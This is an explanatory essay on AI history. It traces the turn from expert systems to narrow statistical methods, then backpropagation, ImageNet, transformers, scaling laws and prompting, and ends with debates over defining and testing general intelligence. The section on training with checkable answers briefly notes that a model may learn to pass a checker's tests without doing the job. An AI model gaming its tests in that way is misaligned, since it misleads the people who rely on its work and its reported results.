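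The expert-system companies had misjudged what customers wanted. As Senator explains, many sold empty "shells" like EMYCIN, although most of a system's cost came from collecting the knowledge to put in it. The programs also tended to automate only a small part of a professional's day. Diagnosis, for instance, takes up little of a doctor's time, so even a perfect diagnostic program would not have saved the doctor much time. Large companies also kept their information in databases, which a stand-alone expert system could not easily use. Databases had come out of university and company laboratories at about the same time as expert systems, and through similar start-ups, but one of those start-ups became Oracle.

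This collapse doesn't explain the original turn away from general AI well, since most of the programs that failed were already narrow. But it did make researchers even more modest. Nilsson recalls that they grew content with "adding bits of intelligence here and there" to larger products, such as databases, spreadsheets and computer games.

### Progress that people could count

While expert-system companies were hiring people to write rules, Fred Jelinek's group at IBM was showing how much a speech-transcription program could do with statistics instead. Most specialists in the 1970s believed that a computer would have to understand language to transcribe it, because speech is full of sounds that could be more than one word, and people use their knowledge of the world to choose between them. Haigh describes the IBM group's approach in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the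 ACM.

The program looked for the words *W* that best explained the recorded sound *A* by multiplying two probabilities, P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*). The first is the chance that a speaker who meant those words would make that sound, and the second is the chance that anyone would say those words at all. Suppose a speaker says "a bag of" and then a word that could be "flour" or "flower". The figures in this example are invented.

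| Word | Chance of the sound, given the word | Chance of the word after "a bag of" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| flour | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| flower | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The sound doesn't help, but the ratio is 200 to 1 in favor of "flour". The program needs only a large amount of text in which to count words, and no facts about baking. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Much of IBM's text came from its defense against an antitrust case, for which its staff had typed 100 million words of legal documents into computers. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe computer needed a whole night for each sentence.

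Faster computers made speech recognition fast enough that by the end of the 1990s people could dictate to an ordinary PC. IBM's researchers had also applied similar methods to translation, with great success. By about 1992, statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in most research on language.

Speech recognition also gave researchers a number to improve, the error rate. They count the words a program gets wrong, leaves out and wrongly inserts, then divide the total by the number of words spoken. If someone speaks 20 words and the program makes one mistake of each kind, the error rate is (1 + 1 + 1)/20, or 15%. When DARPA returned to speech research in the 1980s, it had contractors test their programs on the same recordings, so that a sponsor could see who was ahead and by how much. Carnegie Mellon's budgets for speech and for self-driving vehicles rose while DARPA was cutting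 AI research overall.

Such tests were still unusual elsewhere in AI. In *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, Cohen and Howe (1988) complained that researchers built intelligent programs at great expense and then missed the chance to learn from them by not studying them properly. They proposed questions for evaluating a project at every stage. Over the next two decades, shared collections of test data spread to handwriting, translation, face recognition and many other tasks.

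Reading handwriting was an early success for neural networks. In the mid-1980s the US Postal Service gave researchers at Bell Labs examples of handwritten ZIP codes, because it wanted machines to sort the post. The problem was unusually well defined, with only ten digits to tell apart and a known right answer for each image. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR built the resulting technology into machines that read cheques for banks. A bank could compare the cost of each misread cheque with a clerk's wages.

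Progress toward general intelligence would have been very hard to measure. A researcher who cut the error rate on digit recognition from 2% to 1% had a result that anyone could check, but there was no agreed way to show that a program had become slightly more general. This favoured narrow work, whatever researchers' long-term hopes, because students needed results to finish their degrees and professors needed them to renew their grants.

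### Caution and new names

The failures had also made the general goal embarrassing. Nilsson complained that some of his colleagues concentrated on "weak AI", which to engineers meant tools that aid human thought, because they were so anxious to keep the respectability they had won. Melanie Mitchell, who received a PhD in 1990, recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) being advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off job applications. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, saw "a retreat into specialized subproblems" and wrote that nobody talked any more about reproducing all of human intelligence.

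Brooks's answer was to start with simple robots that dealt directly with their surroundings, as insects do, and work up to more complex ones. The company he founded with his students is best known for a highly specialised robot, a vacuum cleaner.

As McDermott had predicted, people also renamed their projects. Programs that applied hand-written rules became known as "business logic" or "business rules". For example, a rule might make a company's computer alert the factory when fewer than 200 items remain in stock. This is the same if-then form that MYCIN's rules had. Charles Forgy, who wrote the programming language behind XCON, founded a business-rules company in 2002. Senator lists "decision support" and "optimization" among the labels that researchers use in grant proposals when AI is out of favour.

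Some researchers used the term "machine learning" because "AI" had become a liability, but others had never thought of their work as AI. Many pattern-recognition specialists came from electrical engineering and had their own community from the 1950s onwards. IBM did not class Jelinek's speech project as AI either, although DARPA had classed its own speech programme that way. Use of the term "AI" therefore fell more than the work itself did. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak in the 1980s, yet attendance at AI conferences had almost recovered.

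AI conferences, however, had become more specialised. In the 1980s most researchers went to one or both of two general meetings. By the early 2010s they were spread over about a dozen, on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks. Nilsson had warned of this "fission" in 1999. He thought AI's success was causing it, because researchers with useful results in vision or language had more in common with engineers and linguists than with one another. Such specialisation can continue after the reasons for it have gone. A student who joined a vision laboratory in 2000 could specialise without rejecting the goal of general intelligence, and might seldom have met anyone working on it.

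### The people who kept the general goal

Several founders of the field objected to the turn to narrow systems. In 2003 Minsky told an audience in Boston that AI had been "brain-dead since the 1970s". McCarthy kept trying to express common sense in logic, including the way people assume that things are normal until they learn otherwise. He thought that imitating the brain and programming intelligent behaviour directly would both eventually lead to human-level AI. Newell spent the 1980s on Soar, a program meant to be a single framework for everything the mind does. Lenat's Cyc also had a general aim.

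Nilsson wanted general programs to use the narrow ones as tools. In 1996 he challenged his colleagues to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory. Its makers could not prepare it for every task in advance, so it would have to learn from the people who worked there. Nilsson later proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do.

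The group around Goertzel was younger and further from the centre of the field. From 2008 it held a regular conference on AGI. The group is evidence for both sides of the argument, because its members were still working directly on general intelligence but needed a new name and a separate meeting to do it.

A few researchers rejected the goal outright. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the world already had plenty of human minds and "well-proven ways of making more of them". Machines were better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and Hayes and Ford saw no reason to try to make them equal. Nilsson answered that employers would always want machines that cost less than workers, and that scientists would always want to model the brain.

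### Did researchers give up or wait?

The best explanation for why researchers began turning to narrow systems is that they had found that general methods did not work on large problems and specialist knowledge did. The evidence counts against money or embarrassment as the main cause, since DENDRAL was under way years before Lighthill's report and Heilmeier's arrival, and a medical agency paid for MYCIN. Sponsors then strengthened the turn, above all at the laboratories that depended on DARPA, and commercial demand spread it in the 1980s.

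Researchers stayed with narrow problems even after the market for expert systems collapsed, so commercial demand cannot explain why the turn lasted. A better explanation is that narrow work produced measurable success. Statistical programs for speech, translation and handwriting improved year after year on tests that everyone accepted, while nobody working on general intelligence had comparable results. Concern for reputation explains why researchers avoided certain words better than it explains their choice of problems, and the evidence for it is mostly personal recollection.

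Most researchers seem to have postponed the general goal without abandoning it. In 2003, Menzies celebrated how routine and dependable AI had become, but still described general human intelligence as the long-term aim that drew talented students to the field. Brooks (2018) thinks this aim attracted most researchers for the first sixty years, and that the lack of success shows only that it is very hard to achieve. Both accounts are insiders' impressions, and people may remember their youthful motives as grander than they were. The accounts are also more plausible for researchers who called their field AI than for engineers who had always called it something else.

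Many researchers who worked on narrow problems seem to have postponed the goal of human-level AI rather than dropped it. The difference can be hard to see, because few of them had a plan for getting from a cheque reader to a general machine, and most could have spent a whole career without needing one. But the field returned to the general goal quickly once large neural networks began to show broad abilities in the years after 2012. New money and new people explain some of that speed, though many researchers who had spent decades on narrow problems joined in too.

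## How did work on narrow problems lead back to general systems?

General systems grew out of work on one kind of program, the neural network. Researchers improved neural networks by working on narrow tasks such as reading digits, labelling photographs and translating sentences. They then trained very large networks to guess the next word of a text, and found that guessing well took a wide range of abilities. Early researchers had instead assumed that combining programs that excelled at separate tasks would produce a human-like intelligence, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025).

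### Training the inner layers

A network with several layers can do things that a perceptron can't, but it is harder to train because, when it gives a wrong answer, the trainer knows what the output should have been but not what the units in the middle should have done. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, showed how to calculate this by starting from the error and working backwards through the layers. Others, including Yann LeCun, found versions of the method independently.

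Suppose a network has one input, one middle unit and one output, joined in a line. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 2, and the output should be 2.

1. Run the network forwards. The middle unit gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is too low by 1.
2. Find the second weight's share of the error. It multiplies a middle value of 0.5, so its share is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
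3. Pass the error back to the middle unit. Its value reaches the output through a weight of 2, so its share is 1 × 2 = 2.
4. Find the first weight's share. It multiplies an input of 1, so its share is 2 × 1 = 2.
5. Raise each weight by a tenth of its share. The weights become 0.7 and 2.05, and the output rises to 1.435.

The trainer repeats this over many examples until the errors are small. Units in real networks also apply a nonlinear function to their total, because without it many layers could compute nothing more than a single layer can. This function adds one more multiplication to each backward step.

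Rumelhart and colleagues tried the method on two invented families, one English and one Italian, with identical family trees. They trained a network on 100 of the 104 facts about who was whose aunt, father and so on, and it got the other four right. Four facts are a small test, but the network's middle units had also come to represent features of each person. One marked nationality, another generation and another the branch of the family, although the training data didn't include generations or branches.

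### The 2012 ImageNet contest

For the next 25 years neural networks did well at a few tasks, such as reading cheques, and most AI researchers ignored them. That changed with a yearly contest in labelling photographs, which the organisers of ImageNet started in 2010. ImageNet was a collection of over 14 million pictures that people had sorted by hand, and the contest used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each picture and scored an error only if all five were wrong.

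Nobody entered a deep network (one with many layers) in the first two years of the ImageNet contest, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the only one, now called AlexNet. Its error rate was 16.4%. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives 26.2% for the closest rival, a team from Tokyo. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a winning error rate of 3.57% in 2015, against about 5% for a trained human, though the categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which few people can tell apart.

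AlexNet's basic design resembled that of the networks that had read ZIP codes in the 1980s, but its makers had far more labelled examples and ran it on graphics chips, which the video-game market had made cheap. The method also worked on other problems. Communications of the ACM recounts that in 2009 Hinton and two students took a few months to match a speech-transcription system that Microsoft had spent over a decade on.

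Each trained network was still narrow. AlexNet could label a picture of a dog, but it couldn't answer a question about dogs. The method was general, but a developer who wanted to use it for a new task usually had to collect new labelled examples.

### Guessing the next word

Labeling data by hand was a serious bottleneck. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) attributes the failure of hand-built language systems to human annotators, who were "slow, expensive, inconsistent, and finite". Next-word prediction needs no annotators, because every text already contains the answers. The network guesses each word from the ones before it and is then shown the actual word.

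The task looks trivial, and often it is. But some words are hard to guess without knowing or working out something else.

| Text so far | Next word | What the guess needs |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is | Canberra | A fact |
| Three tickets at £14 each cost her £ | 42 | A calculation |
| Anna left her keys in the drawer. While she was out, Ben moved them to the shelf. When she came home, she looked for them first in the | drawer | An inference about what Anna believes |

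Counting which words tend to follow "in the", as early speech-recognition programs did, hardly helps with the last example. Memorising whole sentences doesn't help much either, since most sentences about tickets appear only once. A network with a limited number of connections can predict more of these sentences if its weights come to perform something like multiplication.

The network gives every possible next word a probability, and the trainer scores the guess by its *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word. If the network gives "drawer" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3, but at 0.8 it is 0.22. Back-propagation then adjusts all the weights to make the loss slightly smaller. Nobody has to choose geography or arithmetic as something for the network to learn. But training also favours any shortcut that lowers the loss, so a good guess doesn't prove that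 the network worked out the answer.

### The transformer

Older language networks read text one word at a time, so they made poor use of graphics chips, which can do thousands of calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a design that removed this limit. The researchers built it for the narrow task of translation and trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight chips.

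A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and uses "attention" to mix in information from other words. Take the old linguist's joke "Time flies like an arrow, fruit flies like a banana". In the second half, the network compares "flies" with the words around it and gives each a score. Suppose for simplicity that only two words matter, and that "fruit" scores 2 and "flies" itself scores 0. A standard formula turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The new numbers for "flies" are then 88% from "fruit" and 12% from "flies", so later layers can treat the word as an insect. After "time", the mixture would be different. The network makes many such comparisons in parallel in every layer, and training determines which words score highly.

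When the network is learning to write text, a mask hides the words that come after each position. The network therefore makes about 1,000 guesses from a 1,000-word passage, and the chips can process them all at once.

### Scaling laws

The transformer made it practical to train much larger networks, and researchers soon measured what the extra size bought. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They measured text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a model had plenty of text, its loss *L* depended on its number of parameters *N* in a simple way:

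L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

The formula gives a loss of about 3.4 for 10 million parameters and about 2.4 for a billion. This hundredfold increase in size raises the probability the model typically gives the right token from about 3% to about 9%. Doubling the size lowers the loss by only 5%, but the improvement was steady, and similar laws held for the amount of text and computing power. A company could estimate how good a larger model would be at prediction before paying for it, which made part of the work "grind" in Armstrong and Sotala's sense.

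The laws are summaries of experiments, and one important detail was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in computing power. They thought the earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they were.

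To test their conclusion, they built Chinchilla with the same computing budget as the existing model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion against 280 billion, but was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher by over 7 percentage points on a broad exam of school and professional subjects. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that others have confirmed that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion, although the best ratio depends on the quality of the text.

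Hoffmann and colleagues also included a minimum loss in their formula, since no reader can know whether a writer will choose "big" or "large". The formula predicts only average loss, so nobody could use it to calculate when a model would be able to add three-digit numbers or explain a joke.

### Learning from the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, a much larger model with 175 billion parameters. Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to each task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-3's weights unchanged and instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues.

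After the prompt "hot, cold; tall, short; early," the most likely next word is "late". To predict it, the model has to infer the rule from the earlier pairs. Ordinary text gives it practice at this, because web pages contain many glossaries, quizzes and lists whose first items show what the later ones will be like.

GPT-3 got 64.3% of questions right on a general-knowledge test with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of systems trained specifically for the test that, like GPT-3, had no documents to consult. Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones. GPT-3 still did poorly on some other tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

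Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. It could use an invented word correctly after seeing one definition. The word must have been new to it, but its training data had certainly included many definitions. In practice, either process removed the need to train a separate system for each task. A user could now describe a job the developers had never thought of, and the same model would attempt it.

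### Problems with checkable answers

GPT-3 was trained to continue text rather than answer requests, so it might follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. To address this, developers trained later models on good answers that people had written and on people's ratings of the models' own answers.

They also found that models did better at mathematics when they wrote out their working. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how just adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt helped. Each line of working becomes part of the text being continued, so the model can multiply 17 by 24 as 340 + 68 instead of guessing the product at once.

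From about 2024, developers trained models to produce better working:

1. They give the model a problem with a known answer, such as a competition question in mathematics or a program that must pass certain tests.
2. The model writes several different attempts.
3. A simple program checks which attempts reached the right answer.
4. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

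Nobody has to show the model a good solution, so it can find methods that weren't in its training text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised one model's score on an American school mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. A weakness of the method is that it rewards only what the checker tests. A model may learn to write a program that passes the tests without doing the job, and no simple checker can mark a history essay or a business plan.

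Easily checked results, which had kept researchers on narrow problems for decades, now helped developers to improve general models.

### From answers to actions

A language model only produces text, but text can include commands. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to an ordinary program that carries out its commands and adds the results to the prompt. For example, a model fixing a software bug might output a command to open a file, use the contents to write a correction, and then output a command to run the tests. If a test fails, the program adds the error message to the prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next command. The agent therefore depends on the model's ability to use new information in a prompt, which Brown and colleagues had measured.

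Long tasks are much harder than short ones because mistakes add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its errors, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Training on checkable problems also helps with this, since developers can reward an agent for completing the whole task, including correcting any mistakes it makes along the way.

### Does language open every other task?

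Agüera y Arcas concludes that next-word prediction is special among narrow tasks. He told Musser that language may be "AGI-complete", meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. The phrase recalls the NP-complete problems, which are linked by a mathematical theorem, but his claim is a generalisation from what language models have turned out to do. He accepts that it doesn't hold for people. Some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. He thinks language models differ because their linguistic and reasoning abilities aren't cleanly separate.

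Some critics reply that the models merely fit patterns. Judea Pearl, whose networks had put probability into AI, dismissed such methods as "just fitting a curve to data". In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Thomas Haigh tried to demonstrate the problem with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. ChatGPT explained this perfectly. Haigh then wrote six versions, each with a word or two changed so that switching no longer helped. ChatGPT recommended switching in all of them, including one in which the host had revealed the car.

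That is good evidence that the ChatGPT of the time was relying on a famous text. It is weaker evidence about the whole approach, because models trained on checkable problems do much better on altered puzzles, and an AI proof of a previously unproved theorem can't be a copy of an old proof. The word "pattern" is also broad enough to include the generations and family branches that the family-tree network found.

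The other common reply is about the amount of data. Joscha Bach, like Goertzel an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn better. Someone who heard and read 30,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 220 million words. GPT-3's training text was 300 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much, and later models used far more. The comparison is a little unfair, since people also learn by seeing and touching, and start with brains shaped by evolution. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models needed less text than smaller ones to reach the same loss. Even so, the gap is very large, and Bach is surely right that machines and people learn in very different ways. His point matters most for subjects with little text, and it doesn't limit what a model can do once someone has paid to train it.

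### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that throughout seventy years of AI, researchers have kept building their own knowledge into programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but then progress stalls, and simpler methods that can use more computing power overtake theirs. His examples were chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because the researchers whose methods were overtaken had put years of thought into their subject. Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computing. Researchers plan as if they will always have today's computers, but within a few years they have much faster ones.

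Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that the human effort had only moved. People had designed image-recognition networks to detect an object wherever it appears in a picture, and others had labelled millions of photographs. He also described a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no driver would do, since stop signs are red. He also objected to the amount of power needed. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain, and chips were no longer improving as quickly as they had.

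Events since 2019 have supported Sutton on the main point. Next-word prediction removed the need for most labelling, and transformers with enough training data now recognise images well without the special design that Brooks described. Kaplan and colleagues found that even a transformer's proportions, such as its depth and width, had little effect on performance if its total size stayed the same. But Brooks was right that human ingenuity remained necessary, since people had to invent the transformer and work out how to train it. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) similarly argues that scale is essential but not enough to explain recent progress.

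Language models also fit the lesson imperfectly. Sutton wanted machines that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but a model trained on the internet contains much of what people have discovered, even though nobody wrote it in by hand as Lenat's staff did for Cyc. Training models on problems whose answers can be checked is closer to what he had in mind.

The lesson is about methods, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues, and does not favour general systems over narrow ones. Developers may need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a program that predicts their shapes, but the program can still benefit from working only on proteins.

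### Detour or precondition?

For most of the decades researchers spent on narrow problems, the general methods that eventually succeeded were not feasible. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, needed about 3 × 10²³ operations. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 did about 10¹² operations a second and would have needed some 10,000 years. There was also no web full of text to train on until the 1990s. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends hand-written rules on these grounds, as a way to simplify the world enough for the computers of the time to handle.

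General systems depended directly on some of the narrow work. Back-propagation had its first prominent success in reading handwritten digits, and results in classifying photographs convinced the field that deep networks were worth funding. Researchers in speech recognition made it common practice to predict words from large amounts of text, and researchers working on translation developed the transformer. These problems were useful because they were narrow enough to score, which let researchers tell which changes to a network had helped.

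Expert systems and Cyc contributed much less. Today's language models use none of their rules, and GPT-3 would probably have looked the same if XCON had never existed. That work was largely a detour on the way to general AI, although it paid off for companies such as DEC. The neglect of multi-layer networks in the 1970s may have been a loss, because researchers could probably have trained something like Rumelhart and colleagues' tiny family-tree network ten years earlier. It is hard to guess how much sooner that would have led to general systems, since researchers would still have had to wait for fast enough chips and enough text.

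## Why is intelligence so hard to define and test?

Language models can attempt almost any task that a person can put into words. Whether that makes them generally intelligent depends on how general intelligence is defined, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. They begin *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) by admitting that "nobody really knows what intelligence is".

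The intelligence tests that psychologists give people may not work for machines. IQ scores are fairly stable over time and predict how well someone will do at school, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that the designers of human tests assume test-takers have the basic features of human intelligence. Someone who is good at completing number series is usually good at other kinds of reasoning, so a few puzzles can stand for many abilities, but a program may complete number series and do nothing else. Legg and Hutter describe a machine made of separate routines for the usual kinds of IQ question, which might get a respectable score and still be "next to useless" at everything else.

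### Passing for human

Turing tried to avoid defining intelligence. In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. A machine that can fool a skilled judge for hours probably knows a lot and reasons well. But the game also rewards pretence, because an instant, correct answer to a long sum would give the machine away. In Turing's sample dialogue, the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the machine waits about thirty seconds before answering 105,621, which is 100 too low.

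Contests based on the game exposed this fault. From 1990 Hugh Loebner offered $100,000 for a program that could pass a demanding version, with smaller yearly prizes for the best entry. Legg and Hutter report that the most successful entrants concentrated on faking human weaknesses. In at least one contest the judges mistook a real person for a machine. One of them explained that "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

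Critics of the Turing test have often wanted a harder one. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) lists their complaints that the test is too concerned with behaviour, too dependent on language and cut off from the physical world. Morris and colleagues add that passing it cannot be enough for AGI, because language models already pass some versions.

The philosopher Ned Block objected to judging intelligence by behaviour. He imagined a machine that passes such a test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table of prepared answers. Nobody could build it, because even if each word of a hundred-word conversation had only ten plausible choices, the table would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But if it existed, it would pass without thinking. Legg and Hutter reply that they want a machine that succeeds at a huge range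 of problems, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurd table. This is a reasonable answer for an engineer, but Block thought that whether such a machine is intelligent was a question of fact, and they answer it by choosing a definition.

### Doing people's jobs

In 2005, Nilsson proposed an "employment test" to replace the imitation game. As part of it, he would measure progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do. He took his examples, including paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, geographer and marriage counsellor, from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. He used them again in his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints his answer to colleagues who might call the test far too difficult: "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

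MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) suggests giving machines the vocational exam for each job, such as the test for a lorry driver's licence, but doubts that any one person could pass a long list of them. The test is a little unfair. People could pass many more of these exams if they had a lifetime to train for each, and a machine that learned quickly and never slept might manage that much training.

A more serious fault is that 1,500 narrow programs, one for each job, would get a perfect score. Nilsson saw this and argued instead for a general system that people could teach to do any of the jobs. Adams, Arel and colleagues adopted his goal in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) because they thought a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI was "practically impossible". Counting whole jobs also hides partial progress. A machine that could do nine-tenths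 of the work in every job, but always needed a person for the rest, would score zero.

OpenAI's charter sets a similar test, but its standard of "most economically valuable work" measures the value of work instead of the number of jobs. Suppose a town has 60 drivers and care workers who earn £25,000 each and 40 programmers and accountants who earn £60,000 each. A machine that outperforms only the programmers and accountants can do 40% of the jobs but 62% of the work by wages, so it is AGI if we measure by wages but not if we count jobs. The value of work also changes once machines can do it, as happened with arithmetic, which companies used to pay people to do all day.

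Morris and colleagues object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. They also think a definition should depend on what a system can do. If a system must earn money to count as AGI, a law that keeps AI out of hospitals could delay AGI's arrival without making any system less capable.

According to *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), a leaked version of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. This is easier to check than most definitions, but profit depends on prices, competitors and patents as well as ability. A narrow product with no rivals could meet the definition, while a machine that matched people at everything would fall short if its makers gave it away.

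### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that would apply equally to a person, a dog or a program. They describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. One of their examples is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a clever agent will notice and change its guess.

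They turn this description into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

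If there are only three environments, with descriptions 1, 2 and 3 bits long, their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) A specialist that earns the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the others scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.6 in every environment scores 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 0.525, which is slightly better, but other weights would change the result.

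| Weights | Specialist (1, 0, 0) | Generalist (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| One third each | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.525 |
| 0.5, 0.125, 0.031 | 0.5 | 0.394 |

In the third row, the specialist's one good environment is the most complicated, as it was for Deep Blue. Chess takes a long description, so it has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue scored nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter calculate that even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would rank above it. In the last row, where each step cuts the weight to a quarter, the specialist scores higher than the generalist, as it does whenever its one good environment has more than 60% of the total weight. Whether a generalist is more intelligent than a specialist therefore depends partly on how someone chooses the weights.

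Legg and Hutter chose theirs on the principle of Occam's razor, that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ tests already reward this. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, but its next value is 58, which no one would mark as the right answer.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the broad idea but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The objection is fair, because the simplest environments count most and are nothing like an office or a kitchen. Legg and Hutter concede that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because human brains have adapted to human senses. An environment's complexity also depends on the programming language used to describe it. Legg and Hutter expect the difference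 to be small, but a difference of only three bits changes an environment's weight eightfold.

The bigger practical problem is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter don't think this spoils the definition, since mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern to exploit, even though no set of tests can prove that a sequence has none. Researchers can approximate the measure by testing a program on a sample of environments, but Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test this way is "not straightforward".

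### Why "no free lunch" doesn't rule it out

Some people have argued that general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that no method does better than any other on average across all possible problems, if each problem counts equally.

A small example shows why. A program has seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and has to predict whether the next will be 0 or 1. If every four-digit sequence is equally likely, 1110 turns up as often as 1111. A program that expects the pattern to continue, one that expects it to break, and one that guesses at random will each be right half the time.

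The result is correct, but we don't live in a world where every sequence is equally likely. Bread that fed us yesterday usually feeds us today, and a method that exploits such regularities will beat one that ignores them in nearly every situation we meet. Armstrong and Sotala point out that the theorems allow a program to outperform every human being in every situation a human being would ever encounter. The theorems do rule out a mind that beats every other at every conceivable problem, but nobody needs such a mind. They don't undermine Legg and Hutter's measure either, because it deliberately uses unequal weights. The theorems also apply to people, so if they showed that machines can't be generally intelligent, they would show the same about us.

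### Learning quickly

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and he thinks testing skill is the wrong way to measure it. If two players reached the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, a test of skill would rate them equally, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. Developers can give a system skill through enough training data or hand-written rules, so a fair comparison has to allow for how much each system already knew, how much it practised and how different the new problems were from the old ones.

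Chollet built a set of puzzles called ARC to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest version, which replaces the grids with small interactive environments that come without instructions. A system's score depends on how many actions it needs to solve each environment on its first encounter. If people typically take 20 actions and a system takes 60, the system has solved the problem but learned less efficiently. To beat the test, a system must on average match or exceed human efficiency.

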